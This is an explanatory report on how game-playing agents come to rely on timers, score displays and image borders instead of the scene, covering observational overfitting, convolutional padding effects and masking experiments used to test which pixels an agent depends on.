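# Game-playing agents that rely on the edge of their view, and what this shows about scene understanding

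## What does it mean for a game-playing agent to depend on the edge of its view?

A game-playing agent is a computer program that chooses the moves in a video game. Many learn from the same screen images that a human player sees. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) examined an agent that had learned to play the platform game Sonic the Hedgehog. They drew its saliency map, which shows how strongly each part of the image affects the agent's output. The map highlighted the timer in the top-left corner and background objects such as clouds.

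A timer doesn't show where the next pit or enemy is. An agent whose moves depend on the timer may have learned when to press each button on a few levels, but little about the levels themselves. It may also have learned both, and a saliency map alone is not enough to tell which.

### How an agent learns from pixels

Many of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues built the best-known early example, the Deep Q-Network (DQN), and trained it on seven games for the Atari 2600 console (*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2013). Researchers call the approach end-to-end because the network turns raw pixels into joystick actions with no hand-crafted features in between (*Learning to Play*, 2026).

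At each step the agent receives an observation, which is an image or a short stack of images. DQN used a stack of four greyscale frames, each 84 by 84 pixels, because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. The agent then acts, the game advances, and the agent receives a reward, which in these games is the change in score. The policy is the function from observations to action probabilities. The return is the total reward over an episode, though training usually uses a discounted version, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

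A value function estimates the return expected from a situation. DQN learns such an estimate for every available action, written Q(s, a) for action a in situation s. Training pushes each estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation s′. Apart from a small share of random moves, the agent plays the action with the highest estimate. The procedure doesn't specify that the ball matters and the score display doesn't, so the network can use any pixels that help to predict the return.

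The function is usually a convolutional network. Its first layer slides small filters across the image (8 by 8 pixels in DQN) and records how strongly each filter's pattern occurs at each place. Later layers do the same to the output of earlier ones, combining lines and patches of colour into larger shapes. The last layers turn the result into values or actions.

Other agents learn by imitating players. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form, the network trains on recordings of people playing and learns to predict the player's action from the image, without any reward. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, trained models this way on more than 8,300 hours of human play in 3D games. Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026), in *NitroGen*, used 40,000 hours of public video from over 1,000 games.

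General-purpose models now play games too. *PlayCraft* (2026) describes how models such as GPT-6 take a brief instruction, infer the rules from screenshots and improve over repeated attempts. Most experiments on the edge of the view used much smaller networks trained on one or a few games, so their results may not apply to these models.

### Overlays, scene content and the frame

The edge of an agent's view may differ from the edge of the screen. Mnih and colleagues shrank each Atari frame and then cropped it to a square that roughly covered the playing area, only because their graphics software needed square inputs. A crop like that can remove a score display before the frame reaches the network. So "edge-of-view input" means pixels near the border of the observation after any resizing and cropping, and those pixels can show quite different things.

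Overlays are information that the game, or someone else, draws on top of the scene, such as a score, a timer, a life counter, or a small map like the radar at the bottom of Chopper Command, an Atari helicopter game. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) reports that the score display was the most salient region for a network that had learned to predict the reward from images of Seaquest, a submarine game. The network was a model of the reward and not a policy, but it is easy to see why the score display would be useful to it, because the reward in these games is the change in the score.

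Video makers add their own overlays. The recordings that Magne and colleagues collected show a picture of a gamepad, typically in a corner of the screen, that lights up the player's current button presses. The team needed these pictures to recover the actions. They then masked the gamepad in all the training videos, because a network could otherwise have read the button presses from it without learning anything about the game. Livestream chats and progress trackers often remained in the videos.

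Scene content near the border is part of the game world. In a side-scrolling game, an approaching obstacle first appears at the margin, and a good player has to react to it there. In Pong, a simple tennis game, the opponent's paddle moves up and down near one side of the screen and follows the ball closely. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the paddle and the ball, based on positions recorded every ten frames while a random agent played for 100,000 frames. A policy can therefore locate the ball fairly well without using the ball's pixels. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes an agent that reached the maximum score in Pong while using the opponent's paddle to estimate where the ball was.

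The frame is the border itself, including any bars around the picture and the padding inside the network. A filter centred on the outermost pixels reaches past the edge of the image, and designers commonly fill the missing part with zeros. In *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) found that a convolutional network can use these zeros to locate things in the image. They trained a small add-on module to output each pixel's horizontal position. Its output had a correlation of 0.01 with the true position when it worked from the raw image, and 0.93 when it worked from the features of ResNet, a standard image-recognition network. These experiments used image networks, but many game agents use the same kind of layer. *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (2020) tested agents trained on a car-racing game by adding black bars, 75 pixels wide, to both sides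 of the picture. The bars were meant to leave all the information critical to driving in view, so if an agent drove differently, the frame was probably the cause.

These kinds can overlap. The same work includes an agent for the shooting game Doom that must dodge fireballs, some of which approach from outside the visible area. The agent picks out ten patches of the image and passes only their positions, not their contents, to the part that chooses a move. Several of these patches lay on the status panel at the bottom of the image, especially on the portrait in the middle of the panel. The researchers suspected that the agent used the panel as a fixed point for judging its distance to the fireballs, in which case an overlay would have served the same purpose as the frame of the image.

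### Using a cue, depending on it and overfitting to it

An agent uses a cue if changing the cue changes its actions, and depends on the cue if removing it lowers the agent's return. An agent can use a cue without depending on it when the image contains the same information elsewhere. For example, a Pong agent could use both the ball and the opponent's paddle and still play well with either one hidden.

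An agent can have good reason to depend on the edge of its view. In some versions of CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels, two small squares in the top-left corner show how fast the character is moving, which is useful to an agent that receives only one frame at a time. Dependence becomes a problem when the agent overfits, meaning that it relies on a relation that held during training but does not hold in general. Song and colleagues use the term "observational overfitting" for dependence on features of the observation that differ between levels but have no effect on the game's dynamics or rewards.

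"Shortcut" is a wider term for a decision rule that works in training because of a correlation and fails once that correlation breaks. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to classify the shapes by their position, so it did well on new images with the same arrangement but no better than chance when the shapes moved. The rule about the opponent's paddle in Pong is also a shortcut, but it does not fit the narrower definition of observational overfitting, because the paddle affects the game.

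It is not always obvious which label fits. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks* also contains importance maps for DQN agents in Pong, which mark the ball and both paddles as important. The paper suggests that the agent aims its shots past the opponent, which would be a good use of the opponent's position. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the opponent's paddle as a distraction, on the grounds that the opponent follows a fixed policy and the agent only has to keep returning the ball. A bright spot on that paddle is compatible with either interpretation. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) tested such interpretations by altering the game, including the displayed score, and warns that a pattern in a saliency map does not generally imply causal dependence.

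An agent's score is even weaker evidence of which part of the picture it depends on. In *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024) used a version of Pong with no randomness, ended each episode at the first point, and added a progress bar along the top that counted frames. Because the game always unfolded the same way, an agent could time every move from the bar alone. They also added synthetic images ("distractions") that showed the same information as the game field in a different visual form. They trained agents with different parts of the picture hidden and tested them under two changes. To test new starting states, they ran the game for a random number of steps before play began but kept the bar still, so that it no longer matched the ball's position. To test new distractions, they changed the form of the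 synthetic images.

The table gives each agent's regret, which is how far its result fell short of the best available, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

| What the agent received | Training | New starting states | New distractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game field, bar and distractions | 0.001 | 0.655 | 0.699 |
| Game field and distractions | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.642 |
| Game field only | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
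| Bar only | 0.023 | 0.954 | 0.023 |

In training, the agents perform almost equally well, including the one that never saw the ball. From new starting states, the bar-only agent fails almost completely, and the agent with the whole picture also does badly, even though it could see the ball and paddles. The bar-only agent handles new distractions well, however, so that test alone would not have revealed its dependence on the bar. The experiment shows that an agent can score well while depending on the margin, but because the researchers added the bar themselves, it provides no estimate of how often this happens in ordinary games.

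Imitation learning has the same problem, though imitators are judged by how well they predict a player's moves. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, printed a small number in the lower left of Atari frames to show the player's previous action. In Pong, imitators that received this number predicted the player's moves in held-out recordings better than imitators without it, but earned lower rewards when they played. Players often repeat their last action, so copying it predicts recordings well even though it leads to poor play.

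### What "scene understanding" will mean

Geirhos and colleagues propose a rule of caution, adapted from animal psychology: do not credit a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut explains its performance well enough. "Understanding a scene" is one of their examples of a high-level ability. To apply the rule to game agents, the phrase needs a meaning that experiments can check. It will mean here that three conditions hold:

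- The objects and layout that matter for the task can be read from the network's internal activity. In Pong, a simple add-on model should be able to recover the height of the ball from it.
- Changing that activity changes the behaviour to match. If researchers alter the activity so that it encodes a higher ball, the agent's paddle should go up.
- The behaviour holds up when irrelevant details change, such as the colour of the background or the digits of the score.

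Each condition rules out cases that the others allow. Being able to read information out of a network is not enough, because that information may have no influence on what the agent does. The Pong experiment with the progress bar comes close to demonstrating this. Hüyük and colleagues took the agent that had received the whole picture, froze its convolutional layers, and retrained only the later layers, which choose actions, with the new starting states. This recovered nearly all of the lost performance (0.652 of the 0.655). The frozen layers had kept what the agent needed to play from an unfamiliar start, but the later layers had not learned to act on it properly before the retraining. Steady behaviour is not enough either, because an agent can keep playing well under every change the researchers tried and still be following a rule that some other change would break.

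All of this is a matter of degree, and an agent may pass for the ball and fail for the opponent.

Some researchers use a stricter definition of understanding. *From Gameplay Traces to Game Mechanics* (2026) focuses on whether a model understands why an action leads to an outcome, and proposes testing this by having the model recover a game's rules from records of play. Such understanding would include knowing what would have happened otherwise, such as whether the character would have died without jumping. *CausalGame* (2026) applied a similar standard to agents built on language models and found that high survival in its games did not imply causal understanding, since even successful agents struggled to identify the hidden mechanism. A Pong agent could meet all three conditions above and still fail such a test, because tracking a ball does not require knowing why it bounces.

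## Why does training produce agents that read the margin of the screen?

The saliency map could not show whether the Sonic agent needed the timer, so Song and colleagues tested this with two experiments. They trained agents on 47 levels, rewarding them for moving to the right, until they earned a reward of about 5,000. In the first experiment, an agent that saw only the scoreboard, the block of figures in the top-left corner that includes the timer, also earned about 5,000.

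In the second experiment, the researchers covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training and tested the agents on 11 new levels. The average test reward rose by about 10%, from 1,052 to 1,141 with NatureCNN (a small network from a later version of DQN) and from 1,130 to 1,250 with IMPALA (a deeper network). The standard deviation between training runs was 40, so the gains were about two and three standard deviations.

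The scoreboard was therefore enough for the training levels, and agents trained without it did better on new ones. But it was far from the whole problem, because even with the scoreboard covered, the test reward was at most about a quarter of the training reward. This comparison is rough because the test episodes began from several starting positions. New levels also have new layouts, and the rectangle over the scoreboard left the clouds and textures in view, which the saliency map had also highlighted.

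### How little vision a good score can require

A timer can stand in for the scene, as the progress bar does in Pong, because the game is deterministic and the same button presses always lead to the same result. If Sonic is in the same place whenever the timer reads twelve seconds, jumping at twelve seconds works as well as jumping at the pit. Random moves during training put the agent slightly off this schedule, but the timer is still a good guide. Scrolling backgrounds track progress more directly. As Sonic runs to the right, the clouds slide to the left, so their position shows how far he has run, even if he stopped along the way. In a new level the pits are in different places, so what the agent learned about either cue no longer applies.

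Some games can be solved with less than that. In *Human-level but not human-like*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues gave a deep reinforcement learning algorithm only its character's location in a static game, and it solved the game faster than it did with the picture. Nothing else moves in a static game, so the location fully determines the current situation, and a fixed move for each location is a complete solution. Location alone would not be enough in a game with moving enemies. An algorithm that starts from pixels has to work out the location first. The researchers attributed the result to the algorithm's lack of prior knowledge, whereas a person who sees a ladder already has an idea of what it is for. They also tested people, who solved a game that showed only their own location much faster than one that prevented them from using such knowledge.

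The part of an agent that chooses the moves can also be very small. *Playing Atari with Six Neurons* (Cuccu, Togelius and Cudré-Mauroux, 2019) separated it from the part that processes the image. The encoder built a dictionary of image templates, usually 30 to 50, and described each frame by listing which templates it contained. A single layer of 6 to 18 neurons, one for each available action, then chose the move. This layer had about 3,000 connections, against more than 400,000 in the networks used for comparison.

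Compared on ten games with two other methods that had results for all ten, the tiny networks beat both on three, scored between them on two and fell below both on five. On Phoenix, a shooting game, the networks scored 4,600 against 4,041 and 1,762, but on Demon Attack they scored only 325 against 3,590 and 1,166.5. The networks were at a disadvantage because their games stopped after 200 decisions, and longer games usually give higher scores.

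The templates covered the whole screen, so these agents had information from all of it. The result shows that in some Atari games, an agent can get a respectable score by choosing its actions with a simple rule applied to a short description of the picture. Cuccu and colleagues didn't examine which parts of the screen their agents used.

### How training divides the weight between two cues

None of this explains why an agent that can see both the timer and the pit would rely on the timer. A small example helps. Suppose that a network must output a number z, which changes from moment to moment, and has two inputs. A vivid timer gives 3z and a faint object gives z. With weights w₁ and w₂, the output is

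w₁ · 3z + w₂ · z = (3w₁ + w₂)z.

Every pair of weights with 3w₁ + w₂ = 1 has zero training error, including (0, 1), which uses only the object, and (⅓, 0), which uses only the timer.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. For squared error, the change is proportional to the remaining error multiplied by the input. The timer's input is three times as large, so its weight always changes three times as much. In the example below, the weights start at zero and the step size halves the error each time.

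| Step | Timer weight w₁ | Object weight w₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.5z |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.075 | 0.75z |
| 3 | 0.2625 | 0.0875 | 0.875z |
| Limit | 0.3 | 0.1 | z |

At the end of training, the timer supplies 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 of the output. With the timer blanked, the output falls to 0.1z, although the object is still in view and is enough on its own to determine the right output. In general, a cue that is k times as strong as the other supplies k²/(k² + 1) of the output. Size can add to a cue's strength as brightness does, so a timer that covers nine pixels, each as bright as the object's single pixel, also supplies 90%. A score display is often both brighter and larger than a ball.

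When many sets of weights fit the training data equally well, gradient descent on a linear model, started from zero, reaches the set with the smallest sum of squares. Song and colleagues use this known result to introduce their theory. In the example here, the learned weights have a sum of squares of 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.1, while the weights that use only the object have a sum of 1.

The result also depends on the starting weights. Suppose training starts from w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = −0.3, where the output is again zero. Training adds the same 0.3 and 0.1 as before and ends at 0.4 and −0.2. The fit is still perfect, but blanking the timer now gives −0.2z, which has the wrong sign. More training on the same data wouldn't help, because the error is already zero. Only examples in which the timer and the object disagree would change the weights.

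As in the linear case, a real network can come to rely on the timer even when the timer is no more informative than the object. The 90% figure does not predict the result for any game, because a real policy is not linear and, in reinforcement learning, the targets shift as the agent improves.

### The formal model and the linear experiments

The Sonic result mixes several causes, because the levels differ in both appearance and layout. To isolate appearance, Song and colleagues kept the underlying game the same in every level and changed only how it looked. They wrote the observation as

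φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s)).

Here s is the true state of the game, such as the positions of the objects, and θ is the level. The function f shows the state in the same way in every level, as the drawings of the character and the monsters do. The function g_θ also shows the state, but differently in each level, as a background might. The function h combines the two into one image. Since both parts contain the state, an agent can learn to play a training level from either, but only what it learns from f will work in other levels. The generalisation gap is the average return on the training levels minus the average over all possible levels, and it is zero for a policy that ignores g_θ.

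The researchers first studied the linear quadratic regulator, a standard control problem in which the next state is a linear function of the state and the action, and the penalty grows with the squares of both. The best policy is linear, so they could calculate gradients exactly. By default, f produced 100 numbers and g_θ produced 1,000. If an agent trains on one level, any policy that takes a fraction α of the correct action from f and the remaining 1 − α from g_θ is optimal on that level. This is the same kind of tie as the one between the timer and the object.

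They proved where gradient descent ends up in a simplified version with only one step, in which the irrelevant parts of the training levels do not overlap with each other. If the weights start at zero and there are m training levels, the policy takes m/(m + 1) of the correct action from f, which is half with one level and 10/11 with ten. This is because every level pushes the weights on f in the same direction, while only one level pushes the weights on any particular g_θ. In terms of the small example, ten levels make the reliable cue about three times as strong.

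The cost on new levels therefore falls as the number of training levels grows. With 10 numbers from f and 1,000 from g_θ, their formula puts the cost after training on one level at about 25% of the cost of doing nothing, and after ten levels at about 1%. Random starting weights add an error that training can't remove, for the same reason as in the example that started from 0.1 and −0.3.

For the full control problem, which has many steps, the researchers relied on experiments. The gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs. It shrank when they added linear layers to the policy or widened them. Several linear layers in a row can't do anything that a single one can't, but the extra layers make the policy overparametrised, meaning that it has more weights than it needs, and this changes the path that gradient descent takes. The final policies had smaller weights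 overall. Researchers call this kind of effect implicit regularisation, because training favours simpler solutions without an explicit penalty for complex ones.

Nonlinear networks showed similar effects, but less consistently. On simulated control tasks with ten training levels, extra layers helped with balancing a pole and extra width helped with a swimming robot, depending on the type of neuron. On some tasks, the basic network barely improved on new levels. The team also turned the state into images, using f to produce one half and g_θ the other. IMPALA-LARGE, a deeper version of IMPALA, generalised best, followed by IMPALA and then NatureCNN, the same order as on CoinRun.

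In another test, similar to the scoreboard experiment, the researchers hid f and showed the networks only g_θ, so the networks could do well only by memorising what each training level looked like. With the control problem as the underlying task, NatureCNN managed 30 levels but not 50, IMPALA managed two but not five, and IMPALA-LARGE could not manage even two. NatureCNN memorised the most despite having the fewest weights. But size may not be the cause, because the networks do not differ much in size (about 600,000, 622,000 and 823,000 weights) and the larger two also have a different design, with shortcut connections between layers.

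A deeper network does not necessarily solve the problem. In Sonic, covering the scoreboard helped IMPALA at least as much as it helped NatureCNN. The model also has an important limitation for games, because it keeps the irrelevant part in a fixed region of the image. This suits a timer but not clouds and textures, which move across the screen.

### Information that is missing and information that is misused

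An agent that fails in a new level may have failed to pick up what it needed from the image, or it may have picked it up and acted on something else. Hüyük and colleagues separate the two by treating the network as an encoder ρ, which turns the image into a short list of features, followed by a head π, which turns the features into an action. Let V(ρ, π) be the expected discounted return of a pair. The regret of a particular agent (ρ₀, π₀) then splits into two parts:

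- Recognition regret is the best possible V minus the best V that any head could reach with the encoder ρ₀.
- Decision regret is the best V that any head could reach with ρ₀, minus the agent's actual V(ρ₀, π₀).

A tiny game illustrates this. It shows the current state as a noisy digit, with the time in the top-right corner. Perfect play is worth 4.263. An encoder that gives a random reading 10% of the time lowers the best attainable value to 3.992, so the recognition regret is 0.271. If the head also makes a random move 10% of the time, the value drops to 3.680, which adds a decision regret of 0.312.

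When an agent moves to new conditions, decision regret is the performance recovered by retraining only the head, as in the Pong experiment. Recognition regret is any further improvement from also retraining the encoder. Encoders can go wrong in two ways. An over-specific encoder keeps irrelevant details along with what matters, so when those details change, the head treats familiar situations as new and fails. An under-specific encoder keeps only a cue that happened to work in training, so no head can do well.

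In Pong, most of the bar-only agent's regret from new starting states was recognition regret (0.737 of 0.954), because the bar contained no information about where the ball now was. Almost all the regret was decision regret for the agent that saw everything, and also for the agent that saw the game field and the distractions, when the distractions changed (0.641 of 0.642).

A maze experiment shows that either of the two faults can be the larger. The agent had to fetch a key and open a door in a wall. In training, the colour of the key and door indicated the door's position (red for north, green for centre and blue for south). In testing, both were always grey. When the agent could see the door's true position, most of its regret was decision regret (0.647 of 0.911). When false doors hid the true position, so that only the colour was informative, most of it was recognition regret (0.607 of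 0.837).

The team then tried to make the first agent discard irrelevant details by reducing the number of features the encoder could pass on, starting from 64. Decision regret fell, but recognition regret rose because the smaller encoder kept the colour and lost the position. Total regret didn't improve. When the encoder can pass on only a few features, training doesn't favour the reliable cue over an unreliable one that earns the same reward.

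Nobody has reported this split for the ordinary Sonic agent. The agent that saw only the scoreboard was under-specific by design, but an agent that sees the whole screen may well encode the pits and give them little weight, as with the object in the small example. The two cases support different conclusions about what the agent represents.

### Why a convolutional network can find the border

The argument so far would apply equally to a bright cue in the middle of the screen. But convolutional networks treat the border differently from the rest of the image.

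A convolutional layer applies the same filter everywhere, so if an object moves, the response should move with it and otherwise stay the same. The zeros that usually pad the border break this rule. For example, if a filter adds up a block of three by three pixels and every pixel in a blank image is 1, the response is 9 in the interior, 6 along an edge and 4 in a corner. After one layer, the blank image has a visible frame, and later layers can spread this information inwards.

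*How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (Islam, Jia and Bruce, 2020) tested whether these zeros were the source of the position information that an add-on module can read from a network. In VGG16, another image-recognition network, removing the zero padding lowered the correlation between the module's estimates of horizontal position and the true values from 0.74 to 0.38. The module had found almost no position information in the raw image, but padding the module itself with one ring of zeros raised the correlation to 0.27, and two rings raised it to 0.40. Position was easier to recover from deep layers than from early ones, which fits the idea that position information spreads inwards from the border.

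Later work found individual filters that do this. In *Padding Aware Neurons*, Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023) looked for filters whose response at the border stood out even from their strongest or weakest responses elsewhere. About 2% of the filters they examined in three image-recognition networks met this test, and about three quarters of those responded to only one side of the image. In the examples they looked at closely, the special response vanished when they filled the padding around the image with a reflection of the image instead of zeros. The 2% figure depends on the threshold, and a slightly looser one more than doubled the count in one network.

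Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, point out another source of information about position besides the zeros: a filter covers the outermost pixels fewer times than the rest. Without padding, a filter three pixels wide covers the outermost pixel in a row once, the next one twice and those farther in three times. With one pixel of zero padding at each end, it covers the outermost pixel twice. With enough padding for the filter to slide completely off the image, it covers every pixel three times.

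To see whether networks exploit this, the researchers set a task in which absolute position should not matter. Each image contained a red and a green block, and the network had to tell which was on the left. In training, the blocks were near the top of the image when red was on the left and near the bottom when green was. The researchers then tested the networks on images with the same arrangement and on images with the top and bottom placements swapped.

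| Treatment of the border | Accuracy, same arrangement | Accuracy, swapped |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding, usual amount | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Zero padding, filter slides right off | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| Image wraps round | 73.7% | 73.7% |

The first two networks had learned height instead of order. Like an agent that reads the timer, they scored almost perfectly using the wrong cue, and here they scored higher than the networks that could not use it. The border can also affect what a network detects far into the image. A medium-sized network could still tell a picture in the top-left from one in the bottom-right when both were 128 pixels from the nearest edge. In an Atari frame 84 pixels wide, every point is within 42 pixels of an edge.

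Islam and colleagues concluded from their larger 2021 study that a network without padding cannot encode position, but the unpadded network in the table relied on position completely. Differences between the experiments may explain the disagreement. In the earlier test on VGG16, Islam's team removed the padding from a network that had been trained with it, while Kayhan and van Gemert trained theirs without padding from the start, on data where position was useful. Telling top from bottom also takes much less information than giving each pixel's coordinates. For game agents, it seems safest to assume that unpadded networks can locate the border too.

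Pixels near the border, however, have fewer paths to the output than interior pixels do, so an overlay there starts at a disadvantage. Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) counted these paths in *Mind the Pad*. With the usual zero padding and a three-by-three filter, a corner pixel takes part in four filter positions in the first layer, while an interior pixel takes part in nine, and the difference grows with every layer. The overlay has to make up for this by being brighter, larger or more regular than the scene.

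Alsallakh and colleagues also found that padding can make a detector miss visible objects. A traffic-light detector gave a light a score of only 7% when it lay in a band near the top of the image, but a high score when they shifted the image up or down. The padding had produced faint lines in the network's internal maps, which raised the score for "background" in that band. When they padded with mirrored pixels instead of zeros, the detector found lights there. A game agent with the same flaw might react late to an enemy entering at the margin, which would be a failure to use the edge of the view rather than a dependence on it.

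### Why a fixed place on the screen is easy to read

The later layers of a game agent can use position more directly, without relying on padding. Many designs flatten the output of the last convolutional layer into one long list and pass it to a dense layer, which has a separate weight for every entry. Each entry corresponds to one filter at one place on the screen, so the dense layer can learn that a pattern matters in the top-left corner and nowhere else.

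An overlay such as a timer always appears in the same place, so it affects the same few inputs to the dense layer in every frame, and every frame trains the same weights. An enemy affects different inputs as it moves, so the layer has to learn separately how to respond to it in each position. If the timer and the enemy are equally informative, the weights for the timer should improve faster. This is an inference from the design, and no study in this report has measured it for a timer.

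There is good evidence, though, that such agents are sensitive to absolute position. In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) studied IMPALA on Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. The dense layer after the flattening contained 84% of the network's 626,256 weights. A programming mistake once cut this layer to a tiny fraction of its size, and the agent still played well. The researchers then replaced the flattening with average pooling, which averages each filter's responses over the whole screen and so discards most of the information about where they occurred.

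Researchers compared the original network with the pooled one on frames from Bigfish, a game in which a fish eats smaller fish. They shifted all the characters by the same distance against a stationary background. The characters kept their positions relative to each other, so the best move should mostly have stayed the same. The original network's action probabilities changed substantially, while the pooled network's changed much less. On new levels across the whole benchmark, the largest pooled network scored 17% higher than the original design and had 35% fewer weights.

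The pattern across games supports this explanation, since the gains were largest where the character moves around the screen. Where the camera keeps the character in a fixed place, the original network was ahead early in training in two of the three games, CoinRun and Ninja. This makes sense because each place on the screen is then always the same distance from the character, so "there is a gap just right of centre" is useful to detect. With harder levels and longer training, this advantage shrank and the pooled network finished ahead. Pooling also removes most of the weights in the dense layer, so part of the improvement may come from the smaller network rather than from its lower sensitivity to position.

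*Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) found that image networks still encode absolute position after global average pooling, which averages each filter's responses over the whole image. This is because position is encoded in which filters respond as well as where they respond. A filter that responds only at the left border, like those that Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found, still indicates the left after averaging, because its response can't have come from anywhere else.

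## How do masking experiments show which pixels an agent uses?

Researchers can test directly whether an agent uses a timer by hiding the timer and seeing how the agent's behavior changes. This is called a masking experiment. It is easy to run, but the result depends on what they put in the timer's place and what they measure.

### The procedure

Let o be the observation, a grid of pixel values. The researcher chooses a mask m, a grid of the same size with 1 at every pixel to hide and 0 elsewhere, and a fill b, the picture that will replace the hidden pixels. The masked observation is

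o′ = (1 − m) · o + m · b,

where the dot means multiplication pixel by pixel. The agent sees the original pixel where m is 0 and the fill where m is 1. Values in between blend the two and give the mask a soft edge. If the observation is a stack of frames, the mask has to cover the region in every frame, or the agent can still read the timer from the older ones.

The fill for the masked pixels can be black, a blurred copy of the frame, an average of many frames or a picture of the empty background, but no fill is entirely neutral. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) reports that some agents confused a blurred patch with the location of their target, so the researchers used an average frame instead.

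Researchers can measure a mask's effect using recorded frames. They run the policy on each frame with and without the mask and compare the action probabilities, for example by adding up the absolute differences and halving the sum. If an agent that can only run or jump has a 0.9 probability of jumping on the original frame and 0.3 on the masked one, the change is 0.6.

The alternative is live play, in which the agent plays whole episodes with the mask in place. Scores mean different things in different games, so it helps to give the loss as a share of the gap between the agent and one that moves at random:

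loss = (R_full − R_masked) / (R_full − R_random),

where each R is an average return. Suppose an agent scores 900 normally and 500 with the mask, in a game where random moves score 100. It has lost 400 of 800 points, or 0.5. A loss of 0 means that the mask made no difference, and a loss of 1 means that the agent now plays no better than chance. The value can fall below 0 if the mask helps, or rise above 1 if the masked agent does worse than random moves would. *From Watching to Playing* (2026) uses a similar scale for agents in eight browser games. Its upper reference point is a controller with access to the game's internal state, and the paper notes that neither reference point is a bound.

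Masking a region in recorded frames isolates its effect on a single decision, which shows whether the agent uses that region. Testing whether the agent depends on it requires masking during live play, where one changed action leads to a different situation and then to further changes. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), a paper on robots, argues that measuring an input's contribution to final success requires altering the input while the robot acts, because the effect passes through all later states and actions.

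### Necessity, sufficiency and a level with two pits

In a necessity test, researchers mask a region and check whether the agent's performance falls. In a sufficiency test, they mask everything except that region and check whether performance holds up. A region can be sufficient but not necessary if another part of the picture carries the same information, or necessary but not sufficient if the agent also needs to see another region, as when it needs both the ball and its own paddle.

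A made-up level shows how the tests work and where they fall short. The level lasts 20 steps, with pits at steps 5 and 12 and a timer in the corner. The agent must jump at exactly those two steps, and any wrong or missing jump ends the run. Three policies play it perfectly:

- Policy A jumps when the timer reads 5 or 12.
- Policy B jumps when a pit appears in the centre of the picture.
- Policy C also jumps at the pits it sees, but goes by the timer when the centre is blank.

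A policy with no cue to go on never jumps. The table gives the share of successful runs.

| Condition | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing masked | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Timer masked | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Centre masked | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Both masked | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New levels with two random pit steps | 1 in 190 | 100% | 100% |

There are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 ways to place two pits on 20 steps, and policy A succeeds on only one of them.

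Masking one region at a time correctly shows which region A and B use, but not which regions C uses. Neither mask alone lowers C's success, so a researcher who ran only these tests might conclude that C uses neither the timer nor the pits. Masking both at once shows that it needs one or the other. Testing C on new levels doesn't reveal that it can fall back on the timer either, because the centre is visible there. With the centre masked on new levels, C would also succeed only once in 190.

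Masking one region at a time misses redundant cues. Testing combinations solves this, but the number of tests grows quickly, since ten regions have 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations in all. Sufficiency tests, which leave only one cue visible, require fewer runs. In this level, masking the centre leaves only the timer, so it also tests whether the timer is sufficient, and C passes that test.

The example also shows that the two measures can differ widely. Hiding the timer changes policy A's action at only 2 of the 20 steps on recorded frames, but it makes A fail every run in live play. An agent that tossed a coin to decide each jump would succeed about once in a million runs, so A's loss is practically 1.

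Random masks also get around the problem, because they hide several regions at once. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used them in *Embodied Interpretability* to study policies that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Their method blurs a random set of image patches, records the squared change in the robot's action, and scores each patch by the average change across the masks that covered it. They used recorded demonstrations so that early errors would not compound.

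If the method were applied to policy C at a pit, with the timer, the pit and the sky each hidden half the time, it would find both cues. The action changes only when the timer and the pit are both hidden. That happens in half of the masks that cover the timer, half of those that cover the pit and a quarter of those that cover the sky. If a changed action counts as 1, the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. The sky gets a score even though it has no effect, so the scores are informative only when compared with each other. Zhang and colleagues also computed the share of the most influential patches that lay in irrelevant parts of the picture, such as the background, and found that it predicted how well the robots coped with new conditions. Researchers could compute the same share for the margin of a game.

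### Masking at test time and during training

All of these tests change the picture after training without changing the network, so they show what one particular policy uses. Masking a region throughout training, as the two Sonic experiments did with the scoreboard, shows what an agent can learn without it, which may be quite different. Policy A fails when the timer disappears, but the same network might have learned to look for pits if the timer had been covered from the start. Training with the mask also lets the agent get used to the fill, whereas a sudden black rectangle can disrupt an agent's play simply because it is unfamiliar.

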